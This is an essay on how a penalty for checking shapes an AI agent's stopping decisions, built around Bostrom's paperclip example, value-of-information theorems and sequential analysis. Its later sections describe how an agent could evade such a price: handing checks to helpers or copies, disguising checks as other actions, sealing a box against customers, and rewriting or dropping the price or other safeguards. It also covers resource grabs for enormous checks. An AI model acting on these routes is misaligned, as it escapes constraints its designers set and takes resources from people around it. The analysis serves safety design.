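# Setting an AI agent's information-gathering cost: endless verification versus reckless action

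## Why would an agent that has finished its task keep checking?

An AI agent is a program that picks its actions for their effect on some goal. It regularly has to decide whether it knows enough to act or should first run a check. A check is an action taken to learn about something rather than change it, such as a recount, a test, a search or a question to the user. A designer can influence this decision by deducting some utility (roughly, score) each time the agent checks. If the penalty is too low, the agent may keep checking long after the checks have stopped being useful, and if it is too high, the agent acts on poor evidence.

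The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a very capable agent could keep checking endlessly because it was pursuing its goal well, even if that goal were as modest as making 32 paperclips.

### The 32 paperclips

Bostrom's agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is by the lights of the agent's goal, and expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The goal here is a bounded goal, meaning one that the agent can fully meet. Suppose that any world with exactly 32 good paperclips has utility 1 and every other world has utility 0. (The word "exactly" matters. A commenter under *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong that starts from Bostrom's example, guessed that the machine would just make some spares.)

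Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has made its paperclips, counted them, and is now 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Suppose also that a recount catches nine mistakes in ten, and that the agent can repair any mistake it catches. If it halts, its expected utility is 0.999. If it recounts, its expected utility rises to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. After a clean result, the next recount adds about 0.00009, and the one after that about 0.000009. However many times the agent recounts, the total gain is no more than 0.001, the chance of failure it started with.

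A person would have stopped by now, but an expected-utility maximiser only ranks its options, and it ranks a gain of 0.000009 above no gain. Bostrom grants that the returns from further checking diminish steeply but argues that they stay positive, so the agent keeps testing as long as no alternative action has a higher expected utility.

Even an agent with no craving for certainty may keep checking because of the value of information, which is the expected gain from being able to choose after a check rather than before it. In the standard formal models, as Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper, this value is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never affect any decision. So a recount has value only because the agent could act on a bad result, for example by bending a 32nd paperclip if it finds 31. If the agent had no wire or tools and no way to get more, a recount would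 be worth nothing to it. Bostrom adds that the models rest on idealisations that often fail in practice, such as the assumption that nobody values knowledge for its own sake.

Endless checking wastes the agent's own time, and it becomes a safety problem because better tests need more resources. The paperclip example is a footnote to Bostrom's discussion of resource acquisition, where he argues that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to gather matter, energy and computing power. In the footnote, even an agent with a small goal wants more than a small supply, because it uses spare resources for testing and keeps acquiring more to make further tests possible. Bostrom also expects acquisition to become easier as technology matures. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, a single launch gives it a spreading supply of material, so even a marginal use for the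 material could justify the launch.

### Why the doubt never reaches zero

Bostrom returned to the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this time with a million paperclips. A familiar worry is that an AI that maximises paperclips would convert everything within reach into them. Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number may not prevent this, because the AI may always give some probability to having hallucinated making the million paperclips, or to having false memories of it. Continuing to act, which includes building more infrastructure, would then quite possibly always have a higher expected utility than halting. The book calls this "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary from the same year, describes an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips, for which becoming more certain that there are ten is always worth more than doing nothing.

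Why can't the agent just become sure? A commenter under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* gave the reason in a sentence: a finite amount of information cannot move a Bayesian reasoner from a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to either end. A Bayesian reasoner is one that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

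The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the work is right, divided by its probability if the work is wrong. In the example, the agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the work is right. A clean recount is certain if the paperclips are right and has one chance in ten if they are wrong, so the ratio is 10 and the odds become 9,990 to 1. If each recount fails independently of the others, twenty clean recounts give odds of 999 followed by twenty zeros, which is absurdly high but still finite. A probability of exactly 1 requires infinite odds, so the agent can't reach it through any finite number of checks with finite likelihood ratios.

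The agent always has some residual doubt, meaning the probability of error that remains after the checks made so far. A single observation could rule out error only if it were impossible in every world where the work is wrong, which would make the ratio's denominator zero. No observation meets that condition, because an agent with hallucinations or false memories could have any experience, including that of a perfect count.

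Delusion also changes which checks are worth making. An agent that hallucinated its paperclips would probably hallucinate the recounts too, so a clean recount does almost nothing to rule out delusion. Suppose the agent gives delusion a one-in-a-million chance, and each ordinary recount cuts its doubt about a plain miscount by a factor of ten. After five recounts, delusion makes up about 99% of the remaining doubt, so a sixth is nearly worthless. A different kind of check, using separate sensors or a second machine with its own memory, might still be useful, but it takes more work to build than recounting the same tray.

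Other people in the LessWrong thread looked for a point where the machine's uncertainty would end. One suggested that its main uncertainty would soon be about meaning (are these what the user calls paperclips?), so any decent system would ask the user. Someone replied that the machine would ask, and do various other things too, but would never find that its confidence had reached a maximum. The problem remains even when the task doesn't involve the physical world. Another commenter pointed out that an AI told to calculate pi to ten decimal places can doubt its own calculation.

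Another objection in the same thread is that programs check only what someone has written them to check. A script that factorises a number runs through its lines and ends without checking the factors. This is true of scripts, but Bostrom's argument is about an agent that takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility. Nobody has to write a recount routine for that agent, because recounting is already one of its available actions and has the highest expected utility. How much the argument matters for a real system depends on how closely the system fits that description. The post's own solution, an agent that halts as soon as its confidence passes a fixed threshold, departs from the description by adding a rule that does not come from expected utility.

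### No relevant cost

Bostrom's footnote says that an agent with a bounded goal "could" pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", which is a narrower claim than that it will check forever. The rest of the paper is consistent with this. He says an agent might prefer less knowledge where acquiring it takes time and effort. Agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources may often find that gathering them isn't worth the effort, and the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power.

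The words "to the agent" matter in that condition. A commenter under *Superintelligence 12* objected that limits on matter, energy and time always prevent real maximisation, and that no one would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. But the owner gets that bill, and if the agent's utility depends only on whether there are 32 paperclips, the amount of electricity it uses doesn't affect its utility. The owner's anger would matter to the agent only to the extent that it threatened the paperclips or the agent's ability to fix them.

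What a check uses up or puts at risk does not depend on the penalty the designer gives the agent for checking, though the two are easy to confuse. In Bostrom's example, the penalty is always zero. The checks use only a few seconds of camera time at first but, if the agent is capable enough, they eventually take everything the people around it were using.

A modest goal makes this worse. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop recounting, because it could spend the time making more. The agent that has finished its 32 paperclips lacks that reason, because its utility function assigns no value to anything else it could do with the time. Keeping the goal small, which seemed to make it safe, therefore removes one of the usual reasons to leave a finished job alone.

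An agent that has finished its task keeps checking because it doesn't account for the true cost of checking. This is called over-verification, which means continuing to check even though the true cost exceeds the value.

### Charging for checks

If the argument holds only when checking costs the agent nothing, the obvious solution is to add a cost. Several people in the 2013 thread immediately suggested this. One called a resource cost the most parsimonious solution, because it would automatically make the agent not want to check past a certain point. The same commenter added that the cost should also apply to any agents that the AI makes to act on its behalf. Otherwise, the agent could avoid the cost by building a second machine to do the recounting.

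Two other readers posted answers in ROT13, a letter-swapping cipher forums use to hide spoilers. One proposed penalizing delay by giving the agent the goal of making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible. This reader expected the agent to keep verifying until the benefit of halting outweighed the remaining uncertainty. The other proposed a budget, with the agent seeking the highest available confidence "using only X resources". A further commenter wanted a boredom function, so that the AI would tire of checking its work and move on. *Superintelligence 12* adds short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, either of which would make long investments in infrastructure less attractive.

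The proposal for a resource cost came without a figure, and a lot depends on the figure. Go back to the agent that is 99.9% sure of its paperclips, and suppose that the true cost of a recount, on the same scale of utility, is 0.0001. The first recount is worth 0.0009, so the agent ought to make it. The second is worth about 0.00009, slightly less than it costs, so the agent ought to stop there. Now let the designer choose a price and let the agent compare each recount with that price:

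| Price of a recount | Recounts the agent makes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end to them | over-verification |
| 0.00001 | 2 | one recount too many |
| 0.0001 (the true cost) | 1 | the right number |
| 0.002 | 0 | reckless action |

Reckless action means acting when a further check, or a series of checks, was worth its true cost. In the paperclip example, the harm is that someone occasionally opens a box and finds 31. With the same assigned cost, an agent clearing out old files might delete a folder without checking whether anyone still uses it. Endless verification and reckless action are both relative to the true cost, so an agent can respond rationally to its assigned cost and still check far too much or far too little. For the same reason, an observer can learn little from the number of checks alone, since forty tests may be too few before an agent changes a pacemaker's software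 and two may be too many for a shopping list.

One price in the table is exactly right, but only for a single task in which the doubt, the reliability of the recount and its true cost were all known in advance. It also depended on the stakes, the utility lost if the agent stops or acts while it is wrong, which the example set at 1. A designer usually fixes a price before knowing which tasks the agent will get. On the next task, a mistake may be a thousand times worse, or a check may tie up a laboratory for a week. The agent's stopping rule (the condition under which it ends its checks and acts or halts) depends on the price together with these other quantities, which change from task to task while the price stays fixed. Can one fixed price still prevent both endless checking and reckless action?

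## How does an agent weigh one more check against its price?

An agent that maximises expected utility treats the price of a check like any other loss, so it checks only when it expects the information to be worth more than the price. The effect of a price therefore depends on how much a check is worth to the agent and how fast that worth falls as clean results accumulate.

### What a check is worth

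In a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate the value of information. His example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what the job will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely) or what its competitors' lowest bid will be (anything from 0 to 2). Its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

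Suppose a clairvoyant offers to tell the company one of these numbers before it bids. If the company learns its own cost, it can adjust its bid, and its expected profit rises to 28/96. If it learns the lowest competing bid, it can bid just under that figure, or stay out when the contract would probably lose money, and its expected profit rises to 54/96. Knowing the competing bid is therefore worth 27/96, compared with only 1/96 for knowing the cost, although the range of possible bids is just twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Howard explains that the company can do much more with the competing bid, because knowing it lets the company control whether it gets the contract.

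The general definition is a difference between two expected utilities:

value of a check = expected utility of choosing after the result − expected utility of choosing now

No check can be worth more than perfect knowledge of the same thing, so Howard used the value of consulting a clairvoyant as an upper limit on the value of any experiment. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its paperclip count is right and would lose 1 unit of utility by halting with a wrong count. Learning the truth from a clairvoyant would be worth 0.1 units, assuming the agent could then fix any error. The agent should therefore skip any check that would reduce its utility by more than 0.1 units, however thorough the check is.

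### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free observation never lowers an agent's expected utility. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that prompted it. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the jockey alone or from everything known about the race. Ayer's puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the answer that uses more evidence if each is the correct probability relative to its evidence. Good's answer was that the bettor can expect to choose at least as well with more evidence.

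For the proof, suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts and can first make a free observation. Let A be the act that looks best before the observation.

1. Whatever the observation shows, the agent can still choose A afterwards. So after each result, the best available act is at least as good as A.
2. Since this is true after each result, it is also true on average, weighting each result by its probability.
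3. The average of A's expected utilities over all the results is just A's expected utility now.

Looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing A now. In symbols, with results E₁, E₂ and so on, and acts A₁, A₂ and so on:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

On the left side, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right side it has to pick one act for all of them. The two sides are equal only if one act is best after every result, in which case the observation could not change the choice.

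Before his death in 1930, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proved much the same thing as Good in a note later published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. According to its preamble, the theorem explains why we should continue to make new observations. Torsell also credits two other precursors to Good, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used.

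The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that observing does not change the thing that matters. A nurse who opens a sterile packet to check that the contents are sterile violates the last assumption. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Wheeler reports a common Bayesian reply that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, the nurse's check had a cost because it used up a sterile packet.

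Good claimed the result only "provided that the cost is negligible", and every recount meets that condition when checks cost Bostrom's paperclip agent nothing. By Good's inequality, the agent can't expect to lose by recounting, and it expects to gain as long as it thinks a recount might still catch an error. Good also counted looking up evidence one already has as an observation. By that reasoning, an agent with free checks has a reason to reread its logs as well as recount the tray, if anything in the logs could change what it does.

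If a check is worthless and its price is zero, the agent is indifferent between running it and stopping, so something outside its utility function has to break the tie. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), a paper on how a program should choose which simulations to run before it acts, stipulates that ties go to stopping. With any price above zero, the agent would prefer to stop without that stipulation.

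### A recount with a price

The following model is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent has made its paperclips and counted them once.

- The count is wrong with probability p = 0.1.
- Each recount finds an existing error with probability d = 0.9. It never raises a false alarm, and recounts fail independently of one another.
- If a recount finds an error, the agent repairs it for free and the task ends.
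- The stakes are L = 1, which is the utility the agent loses if it halts with a wrong count.
- The price of each recount is c.

A recount helps only if there is an error and the recount finds it, and then it saves the agent L. So

value of the next recount = doubt × d × L

and the agent recounts as long as this exceeds c.

If each recount has a price of 0.002 and the agent starts with a doubt of 0.1, the first recount is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, far more than its price. Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 have a correct count and 100 have a wrong one. The recount catches 90 of the wrong counts, so 910 agents see a clean result, and 10 of them have a wrong count. A clean result therefore lowers the doubt to 10/910, or about 0.011, and a second recount is worth about 0.0099. That is still more than 0.002, so the agent recounts again. Another clean result lowers the doubt to 1/901, or about 0.0011.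 A third recount would be worth about 0.001, less than its price, so the agent halts.

The same reasoning gives the doubt after any number n of clean recounts:

doubt after n clean recounts = p(1 − d)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − d)ⁿ)

The numerator is the probability that the count is wrong and all n recounts missed the error. The denominator is the total probability of n clean recounts, whether the count is right or wrong.

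### Why one step ahead is far enough to look

The agent in this model uses a myopic rule, which values the next recount as if no other could follow it. In general, such a rule can stop too early. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not give enough confidence that a city is safe, while two or more could. A manager who looked only one simulation ahead would see no point in running it. Howard's bidding example shows a milder version of this effect. Knowing both the cost and the competing bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than 28/96, the sum of their separate values.

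None of this happens with the recounts. Suppose the agent considers a plan to make up to m more of them, stopping early if it finds an error. The expected gain from the whole plan is a sum with one term for each planned recount:

(chance that the agent gets as far as this recount) × (doubt at that point × d × L − c)

Doubt only falls as clean results come in, so if the bracket is zero or negative for the next recount, it is negative for all the later ones. No series of recounts is then better than halting, and the agent should halt. If the bracket is positive for the next recount, making that recount and then halting is better than halting now. The one-step rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

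This argument still holds when a recount finds an error, because the agent repairs the error and has no doubt left to resolve. If recounts sometimes raised false alarms, a bad result might itself need checking, and the agent would have to consider what it would do after that.

Hay and colleagues make the point more generally in two theorems. First, whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best possible rule does too, so the one-step rule can only err by stopping too soon. Second, if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could still reach, then stopping now is the best choice. The recounting agent meets this condition once its doubt is low enough, because further recounts can only lower its doubt or remove it. Callaway and colleagues describe the favourable case for the one-step rule as one of diminishing returns, where each computation improves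 the decision by less than the one before.

Adding up the losses for whole plans confirms the result. If each recount adds 0.002 to the loss, the average loss is 0.1 when the agent stops immediately. It falls to 0.012 with one recount, which is 0.01 from the chance of missing an error plus 0.002 for the recount. It is about 0.0048 with up to two recounts and about 0.0057 with up to three. The third recount removes most of the small remaining risk, but it adds more loss than it prevents.

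### Prices and numbers of checks

The table shows how many recounts the agent makes at different prices if no recount finds an error. If one does, the agent finishes sooner.

| Price of a recount | Recounts before halting | Doubt when it halts | Value of the recount it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0099 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0002 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |
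| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² | 11 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0 | no end | never reaches 0 | never reaches 0 |

The price of a recount has little effect on how many the agent makes. The price in the sixth row is a hundred billion times smaller than the price in the top row, and at that price the agent recounts eleven times. Each tenfold cut in the price adds about one recount, because a clean recount divides the odds of an error by ten and so divides the value of the next recount by about ten. For these numbers, log₁₀(0.1/c), rounded up, very closely approximates the number of recounts.

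The number of checks that a tenfold price cut adds depends on how reliably each check catches errors. If each recount caught only half of the errors, a clean result would halve the odds of an error, and the agent would need about 3.3 more recounts for every tenfold cut. If each recount caught 99% of errors, a tenfold cut would add one recount about half the time. An agent with less reliable checks therefore makes more of them when the price is low, but it may make none when the price is high. With a 50% detection rate, the first recount is worth only 0.05, so at a price of 0.07 the agent would skip a recount that it would have made with the better method.

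Lowering the price from 0.002 to two trillionths adds only nine recounts, but lowering it from there to zero, as in the last row, adds infinitely many. In this model, even a minuscule price is enough to make the agent stop eventually, though it may still make many more checks than their true cost justifies.

The model also leaves out errors that recounting can't find, such as misreading the order. Like the delusions in Bostrom's example, these errors would leave the agent with more doubt but wouldn't make another recount more worthwhile. An agent can therefore be quite unsure of its work and still be right to stop recounting.

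### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians studied this decision long before AI agents had to make it. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis met a version of it during the Second World War at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to a lecture co-written by Coleman, their problem led the mathematician Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, the study of tests that use the results so far to decide whether to collect more data.

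Wald's test of 1945 compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. While the product stays between a lower and an upper limit, the observer keeps collecting. Once it crosses a limit, the observer stops and accepts the hypothesis assigned to that limit. The observer sets the limits from the error rates they will tolerate, so they don't have to put a price on each observation.

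The Bayesian version adds a cost for sampling. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an agent that chooses at each stage between taking a definite action and continuing to sample, with one cost for an inappropriate action and another for sampling. They described the best rule under very general assumptions and gave explicit solutions for the case of two actions, random sampling and a sampling cost proportional to the number of observations. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, likewise considered both the losses from wrong decisions and the cost of experimentation. The recounting agent has the same two costs, L for a wrong decision and c for an observation. Its problem is easier because a detected error decides the question at once, while a clean recount only shifts the odds by a factor of ten.

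Hay and colleagues give an example inspired by Wald's test. An agent must choose between an option known to succeed half the time and one that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It considers those two rates equally likely. Before choosing, it can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation reduces its payoff by c. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the option's success rate is two-thirds, and each failure halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of successes and failures, and the best rule is to keep simulating until either outnumbers the other by a certain amount.

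Hay and colleagues don't tabulate the required lead for each cost, but it follows from their set-up. If a successful choice is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.001, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which takes about 14 simulations on average. At a cost of 0.0001 it should wait for a lead of nine, which takes about 27, and at 0.00001 a lead of twelve, which takes about 36. Each tenfold cut in cost adds roughly ten simulations, compared with one recount in the paperclip task.

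The one-step rule does badly in this example. Once the agent has a lead of one success, one more simulation can't give it a reason to switch, because a success would strengthen the case for the uncertain option and a failure would only bring the agent back to a tie. The rule therefore assigns no value to the next simulation and stops after one if simulating carries any penalty, however small.

Both examples fit a result that the statistician Herman Chernoff published in 1959. As the cost c of an observation shrinks towards zero, the number of observations in a good sequential procedure grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/c. The multiplier depends on how strongly an average observation favours the true hypothesis over the false one. If the number of paperclips is right, each recount multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by ten, so the agent needs one more recount for each tenfold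 cut in c. In Hay and colleagues' example, two-thirds of the observations double the odds in favour of the truth and one-third halve them, which gives an average of one net doubling every three observations. A tenfold cut in c requires about 3.3 more doublings, or about ten more observations.

The logarithm of 1/c grows without limit as the price c approaches zero, but so slowly that c has to be extremely small before an agent with decent checks makes even a few dozen of them. The logarithm describes the average number of checks, and a single run can last far longer. At any price above zero, there is a fixed limit on how many times the recounting agent will recount. The simulating agent has no such limit, because a success and a failure cancel out, so a long enough string of alternating results would keep it sampling past any number fixed in advance.

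## Does any price above zero end the checking?

The recounting agent halts at any price above zero, but recounts are an easy case, because each clean result makes the next recount less useful. Hay and colleagues proved that a fixed price also ends the checking in a much wider class of problems. Their agent chooses among actions with utilities between 0 and 1, and can first run any number of checks, each at the same cost c.

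### A limit on the average

The theorem limits the average number of checks that the best policy makes:

average number of checks ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c

The value of perfect information is how much the agent, before it starts checking, would expect to gain from consulting Howard's clairvoyant, who knows the truth. Hay and colleagues don't give a separate proof of the result, but it follows in four steps.

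1. A policy's expected utility is the expected utility of the final choice, minus c times the average number of checks.
2. The best policy does at least as well as choosing now, because choosing now is one of the options.
3. The final choice can't be better on average than a choice made with perfect information.
4. So c times the average number of checks is no larger than the gap between choosing with perfect information and choosing now. Dividing by c gives the limit.

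It also follows that the agent eventually stops checking. If the average number of checks were infinite, the agent would expect to lose an infinite amount of utility, which it could avoid by choosing at once. The average is therefore finite, so the probability that the agent checks forever is zero.

In the paperclip model, perfect information is worth 0.1, so at a price of 0.002 the limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.002 = 50 recounts. The agent makes 1.91 on average, because it always does a first recount and does a second in 91% of cases. The limit is much higher because it allows for an agent that spends the full value of perfect information on recounts, while this agent gets nearly all of that value from two good recounts.

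The theorem needs a price that stays the same, or at least never falls below some fixed positive amount. Suppose a designer charges 0.002 for the first recount and half as much for each one after that, and each recount catches 40% of errors. A clean recount multiplies the odds of an error by 0.6 but the price by 0.5, so each recount is worth more relative to its price than the one before. If the number of paperclips is right, the agent never halts, even though every recount has a price above zero, and the total charge never exceeds 0.004.

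The stakes also have to be finite. If the agent could lose an unlimited amount by being wrong, perfect information might be worth an unlimited amount, and dividing that by c would give no limit on the checking.

### Can the best policy "compute forever"?

Hay and colleagues say in their introduction that an optimal policy can "compute forever", which seems to contradict their own theorem. They are referring to their example inspired by Wald's test, where the uncertain option succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time.

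Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent faces the same problem it faced at the beginning, apart from the utility it has already lost by simulating, so if simulating was worthwhile at the beginning, it still is.

From a level score, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, which appears to be a slip.) The probability that the first ten pairs all cancel is therefore about 3 in 10,000. This probability shrinks with every further pair but never reaches zero, so there is no hard limit on the number of simulations. The agent would simulate forever only if every pair cancelled, which is possible in principle but has probability zero. This is compatible with the theorem.

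Long runs are rare. At a cost of 0.001, about one run in 135 goes past 50 simulations, and about one in 31,000 goes past 100.

Hay and colleagues use the example to argue that an agent can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Here, learning the uncertain option's true success rate would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. An agent that has made 84 simulations at 0.001 each has spent more than that. About one run in 5,500 goes beyond 84 simulations, and the agent is right to continue each time because stopping would not recover what it has already spent.

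Other problems do have a hard limit. If the uncertain option could have any success rate between 0 and 1, all equally likely, Hay and colleagues show that the agent makes at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when the cost c is 0.001. The agent is estimating an average, and each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. A level score after 200 simulations is good evidence that the two options are about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the agent picks. In the example with only two possible rates, a level score can't mean this, because the uncertain option is always either clearly better or clearly worse.

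### Weak checks

The theorem's limit does not depend on how good the checks are. An agent with poor checks can come much closer to that limit than the recounting agent did.

Suppose the price of a recount is one millionth and the camera is so blurred that a recount catches only 1% of errors. The agent keeps recounting as long as its doubt times 0.01 is greater than the price, so it stops when its doubt falls to 1 in 10,000. Each clean recount barely lowers the doubt, so the agent plans 698 of them. If each recount caught 90% of errors, it would plan five at the same price.

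| Share of errors a recount catches | Recounts before halting, at a price of one millionth | Doubt when it halts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.0000011 |
| 10% | 89 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 698 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 4,708 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 38,000 | about 39,000 | 0.038 |
| less than 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent with the blurred camera behaves sensibly given the price set for each recount. Its 698 recounts cost about 0.0007 in total and cut the chance of a wrong count from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. Whether it checks too much depends on the true cost of a recount. If that is 0.0001, it should make only 239 recounts, 459 fewer than it does.

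The agent makes the most checks when each one is just good enough to be worth making. At a price of one millionth, such a recount catches about one error in 38,000, and the agent plans about 39,000 of them, not very far below the theorem's limit of 100,000. For any one kind of recount, a tenfold price cut eventually adds a roughly constant number of recounts, but in the worst case it multiplies the number by ten. A designer who doesn't know how good the agent's checks will be therefore can't count on the number of checks growing only logarithmically as the price falls.

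### One enormous check

A flat price limits how many checks the agent makes, but not how large each one is. Suppose the agent could build a planet-sized machine that counts the paperclips perfectly, and using it counts as one check. At 0.002 a check, the machine gives a net gain of 0.1 − 0.002 = 0.098, while up to two ordinary recounts give about 0.095. The agent therefore prefers the machine, and would still prefer it at more than twice the price.

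The idea that an AI might use up a planet to check something predates Bostrom's paperclip example. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs faster.

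Hay and colleagues themselves call the fixed cost a simplification. The obvious fix is to make the price rise with the resources a check uses. If an ordinary recount takes one kilowatt-hour and the price is 0.002 per kilowatt-hour, ordinary recounts cost the same as before. The perfect count is now better than ordinary recounts only if it takes less than about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. The four-step proof also works with kilowatt-hours in place of checks, so the agent uses at most 50 kilowatt-hours on average, however it divides them among checks.

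The designer still has to decide what counts as using a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent in a universe made of separate regions, some of which don't matter to it. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan in one region that yields extra resources at some point and never leaves the agent with fewer than it put in. Their example of an action that eventually recovers the resources it uses is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

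A price on the agent's net energy use would therefore fail to penalize the planet-sized machine if the agent built enough solar panels to power it, because the agent's net use would end up below zero. The designer would have to charge for everything the agent takes, including anything it later replaces.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to an agent that does care about the region, provided its gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's condition can matter to it. A deduction for disturbing the region therefore has to be at least as large as the gain. This is easy to arrange for the paperclip agent, which cannot gain more than 0.1 from better checking. It is harder for an agent with a more ambitious goal, because the possible gain may have no obvious limit.

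Another option is to charge for the information a check provides. *The Cost of Information* (2018) derives such a cost from axioms, one of which is that two independent signals together cost the sum of their separate costs. The resulting formula uses the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the paperclip example, suppose the designer charges only for evidence that the count is right, and a recount that catches 90% of errors costs one unit. Two such recounts would cost two units, as would a single count that catches 99% of errors, while a perfect count would cost an infinite amount.

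With this price, the agent gains nothing by bundling several checks into one large check. But the amount of information a check provides is a poor guide to the damage it does. A planet-sized machine that caught only 90% of errors would cost the same single unit as a glance at the tray.

### Faults that every recount shares

Recounting can't remove the doubt that the counter itself is broken. Software testers have the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses a test oracle (the part of a test that decides whether the program behaved correctly) that misses real failures. The test generator might also never produce the inputs that break the program. In either case, a bad program can pass a long series of tests. Under some pessimistic starting beliefs, the assessor's confidence stays at zero however many tests the program passes, so the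 assessor needs a different kind of evidence.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found that if an observer allows for a systemic failure, a long enough series of agreeing results can reduce confidence in a hypothesis. Their examples include legal evidence and the repeated tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They concluded that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

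The paperclip example can show the same effect. Suppose a working counter misreads a correct tray about once in a hundred recounts, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the counter is stuck and always shows 32. At first, unanimous results make the agent more confident in the count. But a working counter would so rarely go 1,400 recounts without a misreading that a stuck counter is now the more likely explanation. Recounts from a stuck counter provide no evidence about the tray, so the agent's doubt about the paperclips rises back to about 6%.

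Even a tiny price stops an agent from recounting once almost all of its remaining doubt is a one-in-a-million chance that the count is wrong in a way the counter can't show. A new instrument that shares none of the counter's faults could be worth at most a millionth of the stakes, so the agent would build one only if the price were lower than that. At a flat price of 0.002 per check, the stakes would have to be above 2,000.

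If the new instrument has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding an error, a third instrument would be worth at most a millionth of a millionth of the stakes. A positive price therefore eventually stops the agent from building new instruments, just as it stops the agent from recounting. Some faults, such as a thorough enough delusion, would affect every instrument the agent could build, so they give it no reason to build another.

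### Checks that escape the price

The theorem assumes that every check has a cost. If some source of information is free, then for anything the agent can learn from it, the agent is back in the situation Bostrom describes.

An agent can avoid the price by having something else do the checks. At 0.002 per recount, the agent's lowest average loss working alone is about 0.0048. Suppose it can build a helper that recounts and repairs the paperclips without limit, and that the price applies neither to building the helper nor to the helper's recounts. The agent should then build the helper whenever doing so costs less than 0.0048 in other ways. A copy of the agent would work equally well if the price applied only to the original.

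Charging the agent for checks done by anything it makes would close this gap, but it is hard to define what counts as something the agent made. In the thread under *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a commenter described the same difficulty for an AI ordered to halt together with every machine it has programmed. The AI could get around the order by programming machines indirectly. If the order also covered indirect influence, it would cover everyone the AI had ever affected, and the AI would have to kill us all. A price on every check that resulted from the agent's actions would have a milder version of this fault. The agent would be charged when a customer opened the box and counted the paperclips, so it would have a reason to seal the box.

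An agent may also be able to learn through actions that the designer hasn't classed as checks. If the price applies to recounts, for example, the agent could count the paperclips while moving them one at a time into a new box, which would be classed as packing.

The agent might also rewrite the price. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on where the designer put the price. If the price is part of the agent's utility function, the agent uses its current function to judge any rewrite. A successor with no price would check more, so if the current function also penalises checks by successors, the agent would prefer to keep the price. If the price is a separate rule that overrides what the agent would otherwise choose, the agent would see removing it as an improvement. Another commenter in the thread expected a self-improving AI to drop safeguards that depart from maximising expected utility,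 unless the safeguard somehow gave the AI a reason to keep it.

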